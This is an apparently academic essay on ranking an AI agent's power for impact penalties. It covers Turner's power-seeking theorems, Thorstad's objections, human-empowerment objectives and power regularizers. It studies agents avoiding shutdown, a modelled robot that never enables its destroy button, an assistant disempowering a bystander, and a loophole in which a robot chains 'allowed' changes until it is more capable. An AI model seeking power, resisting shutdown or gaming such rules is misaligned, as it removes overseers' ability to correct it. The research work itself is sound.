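Rotating the names of the three items turns X into Y, so the two are equal under renamed inclusion. But an agent that wants only a bicycle or only a parcel prefers X, while one that wants only a chair prefers Y. Suppose 99 percent of goals are for a single item, with each item equally likely, and the rest have independent random utilities. This distribution meets all three conditions, and the agent chooses X over Y at least 66 percent of the time.

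Turner and colleagues avoid the problem in their theorems by allowing only renamings that swap outcomes in pairs. But swapping chairs and parcels turns X into the lottery (3/6, 2/6, 1/6), and then swapping bicycles and parcels turns that into Y. Each swap leaves power unchanged, so a consistent ordering would have to rank X and Y as equal. No single swap can establish that equality, and the agent's choices contradict it. A ranking based on renaming therefore cannot both be consistent and reflect what agents choose.

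Renaming would also work badly in an impact penalty, because a refit that changed the robot's ability vector from (8,2,5) to (2,8,5) would count as no change. Anyone who relied on the robot for furniture would have lost most of what it could do for them. Only inclusion and interiority hold for each goal separately.

One could object that these two relations are trivial. Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, argues that if "power" just means being able to pursue one's ends, power is useful by definition. Tarsney replies that the results also have implications for what agents will risk. Suppose $B$ is worth 0.5 to an agent and $A$ is worth 0.6, but the route to $A$ has a probability $p$ of ending in an outcome worth 0. The agent takes the risk if $0.6(1-p) > 0.5$, that is, if $p$ is below 1/6. Under interiority, some risk is worth taking for every goal except indifference, while under inclusion, some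 risk is worth taking only for some goals.

The relations also cover more familiar advantages, such as survival and free information. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which a surviving agent could usually bring about by doing nothing. Free information never shrinks the agent's set of lotteries, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

A more serious limitation is that inclusion rarely applies. Tarsney accepts that most, if not all, real choices close off some possibilities that the alternatives leave open. How often this happens depends on how finely outcomes are described. If a description records every step that led to an outcome, each action rules out every outcome in which the agent acted differently, and inclusion never ranks two different actions. Designers have to decide which differences between outcomes matter, much as they have to choose auxiliary goals.

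### Why every complete ranking fails

Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no definition of power can rank every pair and still predict what an agent with a random goal would prefer. Suppose the robot has to choose between two control panels. The Exclude panel lets it rule out one of three items, which leaves the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. The Favour panel lets it raise one item's probability to 3/5, which leaves the others with 1/5 each.

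| Goal | Exclude | Favour |
|---|---|---|
| Content with either of two items (utilities 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 4/5 |
| Wants only one item (utilities 1, 0, 0) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that is content with two items rules out the third and gets what it wants for certain. An agent that wants only one does better by raising that item's chances. More generally, if the best, middle and worst items have utilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, the advantage of Exclude is

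$$\frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{3a+b+c}{5} = \frac{3(b-c)-(a-c)}{10}.$$

Exclude is better when the middle item's utility lies more than a third of the way up from the worst to the best.

Two distributions of goals complete the proof. In the first, 99 percent of agents are content with two items, and in the second, 99 percent want only one. In both, the remaining 1 percent have independent random utilities, and every item is equally likely to play each role. Both distributions meet Tarsney's three conditions, but the agent chooses Exclude at least 99 percent of the time under the first and Favour at least 99 percent of the time under the second.

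A complete ranking must place Exclude above, below or level with Favour. If it places either one higher, one of the two distributions contradicts it, and if it ties them, both do. Tarsney gives the same argument for any larger number of outcomes.

None of his four relations ranks either panel above the other. Exclude never raises an item above 1/2, and Favour never lowers one below 1/5, so neither region contains the other. Renaming the items does not change this, because both panels already treat all three alike.

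One panel gives an agent the power to prevent the worst outcome, which it needs if it finds most outcomes acceptable. The other gives it the power to promote the best outcome, which it needs if it finds few acceptable. If all utilities are independent and uniform, two thirds of agents choose Exclude, but that fraction depends on the assumption. The gaps in the ordering matter less near the top, since Tarsney's relations rank absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, above almost every other position.

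### Average power and "most" goals

Turner and colleagues rank every pair of states by assuming a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions. Their measure, written POWER, is an adjusted average of attainable utility:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each state's reward is random between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws. But if $\mathcal{D}$ contains only a reward for being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER.

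To reduce this dependence on $\mathcal{D}$, Turner and colleagues take any reward function, or any distribution over reward functions, and form every version that results from rearranging which state gets which reward. $A$ has at least as much POWER as $B$ "for most goals" if, whichever function or distribution they start with, at least as many versions give $A$ more POWER than $B$ as give it less. They prove that this holds if the futures available from $A$ contain a copy of those available from $B$, with some pairs of states swapped.

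Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the vote with Pac-Man. The player can die immediately by running into a ghost, or survive and get either an apple or a cherry. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Survival is best in four of them and death in two, so survival wins the vote. The paper extends the argument to agents that do not choose optimally, as long as they are retargetable. Roughly, this means that rearranging any setting of the agent that leads to death produces others that lead to survival.

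Unlike dominance, ranking options by which is better for most goals can produce a cycle. Among the three goals that want a single item, option X beats Y for bicycles and parcels, Y beats Z for chairs and parcels, and Z beats X for chairs and bicycles. An appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves only a limited form of transitivity. If $A$ beats $B$ for most goals, then so does any option at least as good as $A$ for every goal. $A$ also beats, for most goals, any option that is never better than $B$.

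A relation with cycles is useless for restraining an agent. Suppose a rule let the robot change its abilities only if the change was a loss for most goals. The robot could then make these three moves:

$$(10,20,30) \to (31,11,21) \to (22,32,12) \to (13,23,33).$$

Each step lowers two of the three entries, so the rule allows it. Yet the robot ends up more capable for every goal than when it began. Dominance rules this out, because if no step raises any entry, no entry can end higher than it started.

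Cycles can arise with measures that take more than two values, such as attainable utility. They can't arise when the measure records only whether an option is optimal for a given goal, because options are then compared by the number of goals for which each is optimal, and numbers can't form a cycle. Turner and colleagues give a related warning about POWER. Shutdown may give less POWER than one room under most distributions, and that room may give less than another under most distributions, without both comparisons holding together under most distributions.

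### Seeking power in one state and giving it up in another

Once a designer fixes one distribution and one discount factor, POWER gives every action in a given state a number, so those actions form a total order. This still doesn't completely rank agents, because a policy covers many states. Turner points out in his dissertation that one policy may maximize POWER in one state and minimize it in another, just as a consumer earns money in order to spend it.

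Turner ranks one policy above another only if it seeks at least as much POWER in every state. Suppose one robot takes the master key whenever it finds the key on its hook, but gives it to anyone who asks. Another never takes the key, but refuses to return it if someone hands it over. The first robot seeks more power when the key is on the hook, and the second seeks more when it is holding the key, so neither ranks above the other. A designer could average over states, but would then have to decide how much each one matters.

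The ranking of actions can also change with the discount factor. Near 0, if rewards are independent and identically distributed and actions are deterministic, the most POWER-seeking action leads to the state with the most immediate successors. Near 1, the states the agent can reach in the long run matter more. At exactly 1, if the agent can stay where it is, no move ranks higher than staying, because waiting does not reduce the agent's return and keeps every later option open.

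### What the theorems say about behaviour

These theorems concern what is useful, and what they imply about agents' behavior is disputed. Turner and colleagues themselves show that an optimal agent can be unlikely to choose the more powerful position. In one of their examples, moving to the more powerful of two positions gives a POWER of 3/4 instead of 2/3, yet the move is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. The more powerful position gives access to every final state that the other does, and one more, but for most goals going there is a detour.

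In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises three further objections to using these theorems to predict catastrophe. The first is that the theorems suggest only that agents will keep their options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown, and that a separate argument is needed to show that agents would disempower humanity to do so.

The second objection is that the result may be easy to reverse. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states (such as counting sheep) that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour going there. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see no real difference between counting one sheep and another. But then the number of states is little guide to what the agent wants, and the original argument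 about shutdown relied on counting states.

The third objection is that how an agent would act under rearranged goals does not affect how it acts under the goals it has. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down, even if most rearrangements of its rewards would make it resist. Thorstad compares this with someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. Swapping the values of the two outcomes would produce a robber, but that does not mean the person could easily have become one. The analogy seems fair for agents whose training gives them roughly the intended goals, but less so if nobody knows what goals the training has produced.

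The second and third objections do not apply to Tarsney's inclusion and interiority results, because those results do not depend on counting goals or states. If $B$ lies strictly inside $A$, every agent that maximizes expected utility and is not wholly indifferent prefers $A$, including one with carefully trained goals. Inclusion does not rank Dreamland against the rest of the world, however many states Dreamland contains, because neither offers the other's outcomes. The renamed relations remain open to the objection about Dreamland, since a big enough Dreamland contains a relabelled copy of almost anything.

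The first objection still stands, and Tarsney largely agrees with it. He notes that one person's power, in his sense, need not reduce anyone else's. If everyone in a group ordering pizza would go along with any suggestion, each of them has complete power over the toppings. His results also assume that agents care only about final outcomes. An agent averse enough to acquiring power could turn down a position that is better for all its other goals.

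Dreamland illustrates a measurement problem for designers of penalties. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so losing a thousand trivial states could count for more than losing the one that matters.

### The four possible answers, and two ways to treat "unranked"

A partial ordering can rank one position as having more power than another, less power or equal power, or leave the two unranked, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference. If burning down the workshop took the robot to (0,0,0), dominance would rank the fire below the broken saw, but it would not show whether the fire was twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. Tarsney likewise says that, except where interiority gives certainty, working out how much more likely an agent is to choose more power generally requires precise assumptions about the distribution of goals.

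The permissive and strict rules differ in how they treat the answer "unranked". Let $\mathbf{v}(b)$ be the ability vector at the baseline and $\mathbf{v}(a)$ the vector after an action. For a rule against losses of ability, the two possibilities are:

- **Permissive rule:** block the action only if $\mathbf{v}(b)$ dominates $\mathbf{v}(a)$.
- **Strict rule:** block the action unless $v_i(a) \geq v_i(b)$ for every goal $i$.

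For a rule against gains in the agent's power, $a$ and $b$ change places. A rule may also impose a penalty instead of blocking the action, but the size of the penalty then has to come from somewhere other than the ordering. The workshop actions come out as follows:

| Action | Answer | Permissive, against losses | Strict, against losses | Permissive, against gains | Strict, against gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
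| Break a tool | Less | Block | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Take the master key | More | Allow | Allow | Block | Block |
| Refit the workshop | Unranked | Allow | Block | Allow | Block |

The two kinds of rule disagree only about the refit, regardless of whether the designers are worried about losses or gains. A total ordering would rank every change, so the two kinds of rule would not differ.

How much the choice matters depends on how many goals the designers include. If an action were equally likely to raise or lower each ability, independently of the others, dominance would rank it against the baseline with probability $2/2^n$ for $n$ goals. That is one in four for three goals and one in 512 for ten. Real abilities tend to rise and fall together, as they seemed to in the AUP experiments, so the true probability is probably much higher.

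Still, adding goals to the list has opposite effects on the two rules. It gives the strict rule more reasons to block an action. It can also make the permissive rule block a change that the original list did not capture, but once an action has raised one ability and lowered another, no further goal can make that rule block it. A designer who adds goals out of caution may therefore end up with a permissive rule that blocks less than before.

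## What a single power score adds to a partial ordering

Designers can avoid choosing between a permissive and a strict rule by giving each ability vector a single score, which makes every pair comparable. A reasonable score should also be higher for a vector than for any vector it dominates. Many formulas meet this condition. Under all of them, the broken saw lowers the workshop robot's power and the master key raises it, but whether the refit raises or lowers it depends on the formula.

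### Where the extra rankings come from

The simplest of these scores is a weighted average of the entries:

$$S_w(\mathbf{v}) = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i > 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The refit changes this score by $3(w_F - w_B)$, where $w_F$ and $w_B$ are the weights on furniture and bicycles. Three sets of weights give these changes:

| Weights (furniture, bicycles, packing) | Break a tool | Take the master key | Refit the workshop |
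|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −1 | +3 | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | −1.25 | +3 | +0.75 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | −0.75 | +2.75 | −0.75 |

For the saw and the key, the weights affect only the size of the change in the score, but for the refit they determine whether the score rises or falls. This is true of any incomparable change, because a designer can put most of the weight on a goal that gains or on one that loses. One vector therefore dominates another exactly when its weighted average is higher for every choice of positive weights. Any ranking that a single score adds to the partial ordering comes from the choice of weights.

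Equal weights still rank the refit and doing nothing, as equally powerful, so they aren't neutral. If the refit also raised packing from 5 to 5.1, it would rank above doing nothing under equal weights, while dominance would still leave the two unranked.

A score can also favour some goals without explicit weights. Multiplying the three entries gives 125 for doing nothing and 80 for the refit, so the refit counts as a loss. Adding their squares gives 75 and 93, so it counts as a gain. Both formulas treat the goals alike and respect dominance, at least when all entries are positive. They disagree because the product favours balanced abilities, while the sum of squares favours specialization.

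### One function or a set of functions

Economists have studied the same problem for people who cannot rank all their options. A Richter–Peleg representation, named after Marcel Richter and Bezalel Peleg, is a function $f$ that preserves whatever rankings exist:

$$x \succ y \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) > f(y), \qquad x \sim y \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(y).$$

Here $x \succ y$ means that $x$ ranks above $y$, and $x \sim y$ means that they are equally good. *Existence of Richter-Peleg representation* (2025) points out that such a function makes optimization easier and does not require every pair to be ranked. The weighted averages in the table are examples.

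The implications hold in only one direction, so we can't recover the original ordering from $f$. With equal weights, doing nothing and refitting both score 5, and breaking the saw scores 4. Doing nothing scores higher than breaking the saw under any weights, while refitting does so only under some weights, yet both have the same lead of 1 here.

A set of functions can preserve the gaps as well as the rankings. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) prove this for preferences over lotteries. They drop the usual assumption that a person can compare every pair, but keep two others. One is independence, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change how they rank. The other is continuity, which means that a ranking that holds all along a sequence of lotteries also holds in the limit. For a broad class of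 prizes, preferences meet these two conditions exactly when some set $U$ of utility functions satisfies

$$p \succsim q \iff \mathbb{E}_p[u] \geq \mathbb{E}_q[u] \text{ for every } u \in U,$$

where $p \succsim q$ means that $p$ is at least as good as $q$. If two of the functions disagree, the lotteries are unranked. An ability vector works in the same way, with one function for each auxiliary goal.

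Dubra and colleagues also show how to combine the set into a single order-preserving function by adding up its members with shrinking positive weights. Maximizing that function finds an option that no other option dominates, but comparing options on every function in the set finds all such options. If nobody has left a master key within the robot's reach, doing nothing and refitting are both undominated. A score with unequal weights on furniture and bicycles picks one of the two and doesn't show that the other was also undominated.

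The uniqueness theorem also implies that adding a weighted sum of existing functions to the set never changes the ordering. Suppose the designers add a fourth entry to the ability vector that is always the average of the furniture and packing entries. Dominance ranks every pair as before, but the refit now raises the plain sum by 1.5 instead of leaving it unchanged. A designer who adds up entries therefore has to watch for near-duplicates on the list.

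The bicycle entry alone is not a Richter–Peleg representation, because it stays at 5 when the saw breaks. Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon, in *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders*, study sets of functions that each preserve strict rankings. Each positively weighted average does this, and the full set of these averages reproduces dominance exactly.

In *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) extend the idea to people who are unsure of their beliefs as well as their values. They represent a partial ordering by the complete orderings consistent with it. They also show that compromise is limited. If two people have different beliefs and different values but agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prizes, the only sets of beliefs and values that respect all their shared strict preferences are their own two. Averaging several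 people's abilities therefore makes most sense if one model of the world supplies all the probabilities. If the designers calculate each person's abilities from that person's own beliefs, the average may not match the preferences of any coherent agent.

A representation that gives each option several numbers may not need one for each goal. Two are enough to reproduce the workshop ordering: (1,2) for the broken saw, (2,3) for doing nothing, (3,1) for the refit and (4,4) for the master key. *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) shows that the smallest number that works is the ordering's order dimension. Constructing a representation of that size is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every large ordering. The paper also offers a faster method that may use more numbers than necessary. In either case,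 the numbers record only the ordering, so the gap between 3 and 4 doesn't measure an amount of power.

### Four ways to score the refit

An impact penalty scores changes from a baseline, so designers must also choose how to count gains and losses. Let $G$ be the sum of an action's gains across goals and $L$ the sum of its losses. The penalty could use the net change, $G - L$, the losses alone, $L$, or the absolute change, $G + L$. A fourth score could apply only when dominance ranks the action against the baseline. Dominance doesn't determine the size of that score, so suppose it equals the absolute change in those cases and 0 otherwise.

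The table also includes a harsher refit, in which the robot scraps the bicycle tools and ends up at (8,0,5).

| Action | $G$ | $L$ | Net change | Losses only | Absolute change | Dominance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break a tool | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Take the master key | 9 | 0 | +9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Refit the workshop | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Refit and scrap the tools | 3 | 5 | −2 | 5 | 8 | 0 |

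Under net change, the furniture gain offsets the bicycle loss. Absolute change penalizes both, so the ordinary refit gets twice the penalty of breaking the saw. The dominance-only score adds a magnitude to a permissive rule, and it allows both refits. Because it compares each action only with doing nothing, it also gives the robot no reason to keep the bicycle tools, even though the ordinary refit dominates the harsher one.

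The losses-only score has a useful property. For any positive weights,

$$\sum_i w_i \max\big(v_i(b) - v_i(a),\, 0\big) = 0 \iff v_i(a) \geq v_i(b) \text{ for every } i.$$

A strict rule against losses allows an action under exactly this condition. So with the losses-only score, the partial ordering determines which actions get no penalty, and the weights affect only the size of the penalty on the others. With net change, the weights also affect which actions get a penalty.

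The weights can still change what the robot does. If $\lambda$ is 1, the penalty for the refit is $3w_B$, which is 1 under equal weights, 0.75 if furniture has half the weight, and 1.5 if bicycles have half. A robot that gains 1.2 in task reward from refitting will go ahead in the first two cases but not in the third. A strict rule would stop it in all three, however large the reward. This flexibility is the main reason to prefer the score, since nearly all useful work makes some goal harder to achieve.

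A losses-only score is not a complete measure of power, because it gives the master key and doing nothing the same score. Designers could instead report $G$ and $L$ separately. The pair shows whether an action is a gain, a loss, no change or incomparable with the baseline, but it can mislead designers who use it to compare two actions. For example, the refit has the same losses as the broken saw and more gains, yet neither position dominates the other.

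### When one option replaces another

A score can miss a loss even if it doesn't subtract one goal's loss from another's gain. Some scores, such as empowerment, depend on how many things an agent can do but not on which things. An agent that can reliably choose among $k$ outcomes has an empowerment of $\log_2 k$ bits, whatever the outcomes are.

If the agent loses one of eight outcomes and gains a different one, its empowerment stays at 3 bits. In the example from Krakovna and colleagues, the agent that swaps sushi for a vase would therefore receive no penalty for lost empowerment.

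Relative reachability detects the swap because it compares reachability state by state. The state that has become unreachable adds $1/|S|$ to the penalty if the agent could previously reach it immediately, and the newly reachable state does not offset this. A dominance test would also detect the swap, but would leave the two positions unranked. A penalty on lost empowerment in effect treats them as equal.

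### Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) uses a score of human power as an agent's whole objective. The agent tries to increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have. It has no task reward and does not try to learn what people currently want.

A goal $g$ is a set of states in which a person would have what they want. For each person $h$, the robot estimates $V_h(s,g)$, the probability that they reach goal $g$ from state $s$. The estimate allows for human mistakes, habits and social norms. The robot then combines these probabilities in three steps:

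$$X_h(s) = \sum_g V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}, \qquad U(s) = -\Big(\sum_h X_h(s)^{-\xi}\Big)^{\eta}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma_r^t\, U(s_t)\Big].$$

$X_h$ is the effective number of goals the person can reach, and its logarithm to base 2 is the person's power in bits. Someone who can reach any one of eight goals with certainty has 3 bits. $U$ combines everyone's power at one moment, and the last expression adds up $U$ over time. The robot favours actions with a high total but does not always take the best one, which gives some protection against errors in the measure.

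Each step settles a different trade-off:

| Trade-off | What settles it | Value in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Between one person's goals | Equal weights and $\zeta$ | $\zeta = 2$ |
| Between people | $\xi$ | $\xi = 1$ |
| Between moments | $\eta$ and $\gamma_r$ | $\eta = 1.1$, $\gamma_r = 0.99$ |

The parameter $\zeta$ sets how much reliability matters. Suppose one position lets a person reach two of four goals with certainty, and another lets them reach each of the four with probability 1/2. The probabilities are (1,1,0,0) and (1/2,1/2,1/2,1/2), so neither position dominates the other. With $\zeta = 2$, the effective numbers of goals are 2 and 1, so the first position gives more power. With $\zeta = 1$ the two tie, and with $\zeta = 1/2$ the second gives more power, 2.83 to 2. Heitzig and Potham require $\zeta > 1$ because they want the robot to reduce uncertainty.

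This choice has practical consequences. If the robot decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one, the best number is about

$$k = \frac{e^{\beta_h} - 1}{\zeta - 1},$$

where $\beta_h$ measures how reliably the person chooses. At $\beta_h = 3$ the robot would offer about 19 options if $\zeta$ is 2 and about 10 if it is 3. The longer menu makes more goals possible and each of the first ten less certain, so dominance doesn't rank the two.

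Krakovna and colleagues' objection to empowerment also applies to $X_h$, because it gives every goal the same weight. If a person loses the ability to achieve one goal with certainty but gains that ability for another, $X_h$ does not change. The robot could therefore convert a bicycle workshop into a furniture workshop without lowering $X_h$ for the cyclist who used it.

The parameter $\xi$ protects people who have little power. With $\xi = 1$, an agent that takes one option from someone who has 100 must give two more to another person who has 100, or five more to a person who has 200, to make up for it. If the agent reduces someone from two options to one, no gain for a second person who already had at least two options can make up for the loss.

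Larger groups can still outweigh that person. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, so that $\sum_h X_h^{-1}$ is 1.5. If the robot takes away one person's last choice and gives the other two 3 bits each, the sum falls to $1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25$, and the robot counts this as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham's later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, shows that the loss of a person's last bit outweighs any gains to $k$ others who start with 1 bit each if $k \leq 2^{\xi} - 1$. This limit is one person for $\xi = 1$, three for $\xi = 2$ and seven for $\xi = 3$.

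The robot shares resources equally if they translate into bits of power at a constant or diminishing rate. But if power grows with the square of a person's share, the robot gives everything to one of two people, even with $\xi = 1$.

The remaining parameters concern time. Suppose one plan gives one person 1 bit of power now and 2 later, and gives another person 2 now and 1 later. A second plan gives both people 1 bit now and 2 later. If the future counts as much as the present, the plans tie at $\eta = 1$, while a higher $\eta$ favours the first plan because its total power stays steady. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ determines how much the future counts. At 0.99, the score for a moment 69 steps away has half the weight of the current one.

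These trade-offs also affect whether people can switch the robot off. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. Enabling the destroy button adds one goal the person can reach, but pressing it permanently ends the robot's help. In one example, the person can reach 100 goals with the robot's help and, at each step, has a 1 percent chance of pressing either button if it is enabled. The robot then never enables the destroy button, however many goals the person could reach alone. If the chance of pressing the destroy button is 0.1 percent, the robot enables it when the person could reach at least about 92 goals alone.

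Being able to destroy the robot counts here as one goal among about a hundred. Many designers would give it far more weight, and the measure provides no reason not to. This seems a serious weakness of treating all goals equally if the robot has strong control over its own buttons.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham derive similar formulas from axioms, which make the judgements easier to see but don't remove them. One axiom requires a person's power to increase when ability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Another requires the total to increase when power shifts from a stronger person to a weaker one, provided the first does not end up weaker than the second. Each ranks a pair that dominance leaves unranked. The axioms fix the general form of the score, but the designers still have to choose $\zeta$, $\xi$, $\eta$ and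 a new parameter for aversion to uncertainty.

The paper also suggests using the score as a constraint, for example by forbidding the robot from letting long-term human power fall below its starting level. This constraint would still allow one goal to replace another if the total stayed the same.

In the 2025 paper's only experiment, a locked door separated a person from part of a gridworld. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that an agent can learn to help someone by using a power score, without knowing the person's goal. But the experiment is a weak test of the trade-offs, because opening the door gives the person access to more places and takes none away. A score with quite different parameters would probably have favoured the same behaviour.

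### One person's power against another's

These trade-offs arise in the experiments by Yang and colleagues with a user and a bystander. They measured each person's influence by how much information that person's actions carried about the state three steps later, and compared the trained assistant with one that acted at random.

They define a local trade-off action as one that raises the user's long-run influence by at least some amount and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. With one entry per person, this is an incomparable change. Their theorem adds up the losses from such actions. If the trained assistant's excess use of them, compared with the reference assistant, totals at least $\eta$ over an episode (not the $\eta$ above), and other actions benefit the bystander by at most $\epsilon$ in total, the bystander loses influence overall whenever

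$$\eta\, \delta_B > \epsilon.$$

If each of 20 excess actions reduces the bystander's power by 0.1 bits, the total loss is 2 bits, which outweighs gains of 1.5 bits elsewhere. Dominance could not support this argument because it does not measure the size of a loss, so it would leave a long series of small losses and a few gains unranked.

The choice of score for the user also affected the bystander. The highest and lowest rates of disempowerment both occurred when the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. The rate was 96 percent for an assistant that tried to infer the user's goal and 27 percent for one that maximized the user's influence. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the influence-maximizing assistant already expected random movement when it estimated the user's influence.

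As a possible remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's influence in 110 layouts. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. In 52 percent of those cases, the new objective increased the bystander's influence, and in the rest it made no significant difference. The user earned less reward. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally and say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize. The method also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

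In their regularizer for teams of artificial agents, Li and Dennis define the power of agent $j$ over agent $i$ as the most that $j$ could reduce $i$'s expected reward by changing one action:

$$\text{power}(i,j) = \text{value}_i(\text{planned action}) - \min_{a_j} \text{value}_i(a_j).$$

If all of $j$'s possible actions cost $i$ the same amount, $j$ has no power over $i$ by this definition. Each agent has only one reward function here, so power is already a number and no goals need weighing against each other. The trade-off is between power and task reward. A larger version of their one-move game gives each player six actions. One of them, F, is an attack that earns the attacker nothing and produces the worst cases below. The other five compare as follows:

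| Action | Reward if the other player cooperates | Worst case | Other player's power | Best when $\lambda$ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 5 | below 0.2 |
| B | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.4 to 0.67 |
| D | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 to 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | above 1 |

Among these five, every action with a higher reward also gives the other player more power, so none dominates another. Choosing $\lambda$ is the same as choosing an action. The paper's two training methods found the best action at each value of $\lambda$ tested between 0 and 1.

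A later test of the penalty used a cooking game based on *Overcooked*. Two agents could share a nearby pot, where either could ruin the other's soup with a wrong ingredient, or use private pots further away. Agents trained only on the task earned a reward of 104.9, and each could reduce the other's reward by more than 200 by acting badly. With the penalty included at every step and $\lambda = 0.25$, they earned 94.4, about a tenth less, and these measures of power fell to 86 and 77.

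In a second version, mixing the ingredients caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000, and the researchers used $\lambda = 0.0001$. Agents trained with the power penalty at every step earned 94.2, and each held a power of about 130 to 140 over the other. Without the power penalty, those powers averaged about 140,000 and 242,000. The two values of $\lambda$ differ by a factor of 2,500 because power has the same units as the reward, so neither value means much by itself.

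For larger teams, Li and Dennis average the powers that the other agents hold over one agent, and leave the best way to combine them to future work. The average is the same whether two teammates have powers of 4 and 0 or 2 and 2. Using the maximum instead would favour the second arrangement, which seems closer to the paper's aim of avoiding a single point of failure.

### When designers know something about the goals

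The best argument for a single score is that designers are rarely neutral among all possible goals. Tarsney's proof that no complete ranking works for every distribution of goals does not rule out a good ranking for one distribution. If the workshop's owners expect half of future orders to be for furniture and a quarter each for bicycle repairs and packing, weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 give the robot's expected ability on the next order. On that assumption, the refit's score of +0.75 is a reasonable estimate of its benefit, and leaving the refit unranked would ignore what the owners know about future orders.

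The weights should reflect how bad a failure is as well as frequency. If failing a bicycle repair is three times as bad as failing any other order, perhaps because people ride the bicycles in traffic, the owners should triple that weight. The weights then become 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4 before rescaling, and the refit changes from a gain to a loss.

Designers could also learn the weights from people. People care much more about being able to reach some states than others, so Krakovna and colleagues propose weighting the states in relative reachability and learning the weights from human feedback. Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing their equal sum over goals with an average based on the robot's current beliefs about what people want. A robot that learned quickly would behave more like an ordinary assistant, while one that learned slowly would keep protecting goals nobody had yet expressed.

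Some conclusions hold under very different weights. In Heitzig and Potham's detailed model of resource sharing, people can spend resources to control features of the world, and some goals involve more features than others. The robot divides the resources equally whether it gives more weight to simple goals or exponentially more to complicated ones. Trying several sets of weights is therefore an easy way to find out whether a decision depends on them.

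People who are asked to compare outcomes may be unable to compare some of them. Drago and colleagues point out that researchers who study learning from preferences usually assume a hidden numerical signal behind those preferences, and so overlook such pairs. A person who prefers one result to another has not said how much better it is, but a reward function must specify an amount. Having a reward function can make planning more practical, because an agent with an ordinary reward for each state and action can compute its best policy efficiently, while planning directly from preferences over whole histories can be intractable.

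Learned weights may also be wrong. Designers use impact penalties because they may have specified the task badly, and they may also misjudge which other goals matter. If they knew the right weights exactly, they could put those goals in the task reward and would have less need for a penalty.

Designers who know only a range of weights can check a change against every weighting in that range. Suppose the workshop's owners are sure that bicycles matter at least as much as furniture and at most three times as much. The refit changes the score by $3(w_F - w_B)$, which is zero or negative throughout that range, so it is never a gain. A better refit that led to (10,3,5) would change the score by $5w_F - 2w_B$. This is positive if the two weights are equal and negative if bicycles count three times as much, so the better refit remains unranked. If the owners learned that bicycles matter at most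 twice as much as furniture, the better refit would be a gain for every weighting still in the range, and they would not have to choose one.

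## Limits on each goal's loss, and priority orderings

Designers who cannot settle on weights can instead limit how much the agent may reduce its ability to achieve each goal. The agent then maximises its task reward within those limits:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{task reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_i(\pi) \leq c_i \text{ for every goal } i.$$

Here $L_i(\pi)$ is the expected loss of ability for goal $i$ under policy $\pi$, compared with the baseline, and $c_i$ is the limit. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. A gain for one goal cannot make up for a loss above the limit for another, so the designers don't need to weight the goals against each other.

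They can limit gains in the same way. With a limit of 1 for every goal, the workshop actions come out as follows:

| Action | Largest loss | Largest gain | Limit on losses | Limit on gains | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Break a tool | 2 | 0 | Block | Allow | Block |
| Take the master key | 0 | 4 | Allow | Block | Block |
| Refit the workshop | 3 | 3 | Block | Block | Block |

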